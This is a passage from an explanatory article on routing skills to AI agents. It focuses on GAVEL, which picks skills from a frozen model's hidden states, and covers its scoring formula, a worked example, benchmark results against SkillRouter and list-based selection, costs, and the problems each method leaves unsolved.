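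Effective skill search doesn't ensure that the skills it finds will help. Liu, Yang and colleagues also used this kind of search to recommend skills for Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks from a library of about 10,000 selected public skills. The pass rate rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.0 for GPT-5.4 mini, but fell by 1.7 for GPT-5.5, which already passed about 80% of the tasks without skills.

### How GAVEL reads the choice from the model

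Chen and colleagues argue that the agent's own model can already match tasks to skills, and that the list in the prompt is a poor way to use that ability. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which encodes much of what the token means in context. GAVEL (short for "Glance And Verdict from a frozen LLM") compares the hidden states of the task with those of the skills. The model is "frozen" because training doesn't change it. Training adjusts only two matrices used in the comparison, which have 7.9 million parameters in total, a tiny addition to Qwen3-32B, the main model in the tests.

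When a user adds a skill, the model reads its full text once. GAVEL takes the hidden states from a layer about 70% of the way through the model, shortens them with one of the trained matrices, and stores the results. It then discards near-duplicates, which makes the store about 8.5 times smaller. A new skill needs no further training.

The agent's model already produces hidden states as it works on the task. GAVEL shortens these with the other matrix and compares each task token with every stored skill. In a large library, each token adds only to the scores of the ten skills it matches best, so that the many tokens that match every skill slightly don't outweigh the few that point to the right one. A skill's glance score, g, is the average of these contributions.

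**The verdict.** GAVEL next examines the skills whose glance scores are close to the best, about nine on average. For each one, the model reads the skill's full text followed by the task, which gives two more scores:

- L measures how well the skill's text helps the model predict the task's wording. It is the average log-probability of the task's tokens.
- V is the model's answer to the question "Does this skill provide what that task needs?" It is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so it is positive if the model leans towards "yes".

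GAVEL adds the three together and picks the skill with the highest total:

```
S = g + αL + γV
```

For Qwen3-32B, α is 1.0 and γ is 0.025. Chen and colleagues chose these weights using separate validation data. V needs a small weight because it varies far more between skills than the other two scores do.

### An example with two skills

Take the earlier request to write customers a notice about Tuesday's upgrade, and suppose that the glance leaves two candidates, `release-notes` and `brand-voice`. These scores are invented:

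| Skill | g | L | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| `release-notes` | 0.52 | −2.10 | 3.0 |
| `brand-voice` | 0.58 | −2.15 | −1.0 |

The totals are:

```
release-notes:  0.52 + 1.0 × (−2.10) + 0.025 × 3.0    = −1.505
brand-voice:    0.58 + 1.0 × (−2.15) + 0.025 × (−1.0) = −1.595
```

GAVEL would load `release-notes`. The glance alone would have picked `brand-voice`, perhaps because that skill's text has a lot about writing to customers. Adding L narrows `brand-voice`'s lead to 0.01, and adding V puts `release-notes` ahead. A V of 3.0 means the model gives "yes" about 20 times the probability of "no".

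The totals are negative only because log-probabilities are. A total has no meaning by itself, so GAVEL uses S to rank the skills and V to check whether any of them is suitable. If `release-notes` weren't installed, `brand-voice` would rank first, but GAVEL would load nothing because the V for `brand-voice` is below zero.

Each score improves the result. On SRA-Bench, the glance alone was right 69.6% of the time. Adding L raised this to 81.5%, adding V instead raised it to 83.5%, and using all three raised it to 87.3%.

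### Tests on written tasks

Chen and colleagues compared GAVEL with two other kinds of system. In the first, a large embedding model found 20 candidates, and Qwen3-32B picked one from a list of their names and descriptions. In the second, separate search models made the whole choice, as in SkillRouter.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B picking from a list | GAVEL | GAVEL's lead over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
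| SkillRet | 86.4% | 94.6% | 3.8 points |
| SRA-Bench | 64.3% | 87.3% | 13.4 points |
| SkillRouter's tasks, easier pool | 90.7% | 94.7% | 2.7 points |
| SkillRouter's tasks, harder pool | 89.3% | 93.3% | 1.3 points |

The leads on SkillRouter's tasks are small, at two tasks and one task. On SRA-Bench, GAVEL has a large lead of 23 points over the list, and putting the full text of all 20 candidates in the prompt closed less than a third of that gap. However, the list may have been at some disadvantage because Qwen3-32B had to answer without reasoning first.

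These scores depend on the judgement of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which compared each chosen skill with the labelled ones and gave credit if it was at least as suitable. When the researchers judged 200 of these comparisons without knowing the model's verdicts, they agreed with it on 86%. The model gave credit slightly too often, but it raised the competing methods' scores more than GAVEL's, and GAVEL also ranked first under the original labels.

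GAVEL again had the highest score on all three benchmarks when it was rebuilt for Gemma 4 31B, a model from another family. The rebuilt version used a new layer, new matrices and new weights.

### When the need arises midway

A written task states its need at the start, but an agent may discover one much later. To test this, Chen and colleagues built SkillTraj, a set of 372 simulated agent runs. Each marks the point at which a skill from a library of 6,660 becomes necessary:

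- In 116 runs, the user asks for something that needs the skill.
- In 106, the result of a tool call reveals the need.
- In 105, the agent's own plan creates it.
- In 45, the agent has opened a wrong skill and has to find another.

In one run, the agent has to find out why a test of a learning program failed overnight. This could be ordinary debugging until the agent opens the report, which shows that the program almost never received a reward. A skill on exploration strategies then becomes useful.

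GAVEL chose a suitable skill in 87.1% of the runs. The large search models reached 69.4% when given only the latest message, and did worse when given the whole conversation. GAVEL beat the best alternative by between 8.6 and 21.9 percentage points across the four kinds of run. Picking from a list worked fairly well after the agent had chosen a wrong skill and just described what was missing, but badly when the need for a skill came from the agent's own plan.

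GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the runs, and a Claude model checked that the need was absent before the marked point and present after it, but real runs are messier. The test also fixes when each router chooses, and every run needs a skill, so it doesn't measure how well a router decides when to choose or whether to load nothing.

### The live test with Qwen3-32B

To decide when a working agent should look for a skill, Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier, the gate, which checks the model's hidden states at every token. When the gate detects a need for a skill, GAVEL chooses one, and the harness interrupts the model, adds the skill's full text to the conversation and lets the model start its reply again.

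On the Skill-Use benchmark, run in mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B opened the right skill on 1.1% of tasks when its prompt contained an ordinary list of skills. With GAVEL, the right skill was loaded on 90.9% of tasks.

Most of that jump comes from making sure the model opens a skill, rather than from using hidden states. When the harness forced Qwen3-32B to begin by opening one skill from the list, the model opened the right one on 83.4% of tasks. The large search models, which also load a skill automatically, reached 89.7%, two tasks fewer than GAVEL, and SkillRouter reached 80.0%. Qwen3-32B is older than the skill format, so it probably never learned to read a skill file before starting a task. Its main problem was failing to open any skill, and any router that loads one automatically solves that.

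Chen and colleagues point out that GAVEL puts Qwen3-32B ahead of four much larger models in Codex, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1. But in Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 without any router did better in Codex than Qwen3-32B with GAVEL.

The live test provides little evidence about skills needed later in a task, because only 17 of GAVEL's 181 loads came after the agent's first reply. In one of those, the agent had to correct a PDF form. It had read the instructions and the form's text and was listing the changes when the gate triggered partway through an email address, and GAVEL loaded the PDF-editing skill.

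Chen and colleagues estimate that each use of GAVEL would cost about 8 cents at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices and take about half a second. Three uses would cost about as much as keeping a list of 100 skills in the prompt for 50 model calls.

The greater obstacle is that GAVEL needs the model's hidden states, which developers normally can't read through a company's API. It suits open-weight models that developers run themselves. For Claude or GPT models, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to build GAVEL into its own service.

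### What each method leaves unsolved

Taking the choice out of the prompt doesn't by itself prevent missed skills. SkillRouter and simple preselection both give the agent a short list, and the agent can still leave the right skill unopened. GAVEL removes that risk by loading the text itself, but it also loads any skill it picks by mistake straight into the conversation.

The methods also differ in whether they can choose no skill. SkillRouter always returns its best matches, however poor they are. Li's routing through categories must also name a skill, and the prompt in Liu, Yang and colleagues' routing test required exactly ten files. Liu and colleagues' preselection prompt allows an empty list. GAVEL can also load nothing, either because the gate never triggers or because V is negative. But 175 of the 177 Skill-Use tasks call for a skill, so the live test can't measure how often GAVEL would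 load one needlessly. *SkillBrowser* (2026), which tries to show an agent skills only when they would help, had trouble making this decision on tasks that look like ordinary reasoning.

A choice made before work starts can't take account of what the agent finds later. Liu and colleagues suggest revisiting the selection during the run, and a harness could do this by calling SkillRouter again. The harness would then need a way to decide when to search and what to search for. SkillRouter also did worse on SkillTraj than the larger untrained search models in all four kinds of run. Of these routers, only GAVEL is designed to detect a new need by itself.

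The routers don't affect what the agent does with a skill after loading it. Chen and colleagues report only whether the right skill was loaded, not how well Qwen3-32B then followed it, and Han and colleagues found that agents skip many requirements even with the full text in their prompt. The routers also don't check whether a skill is correct. A payroll skill with last year's tax rate would probably get a high V, because it provides everything else a payroll task needs.
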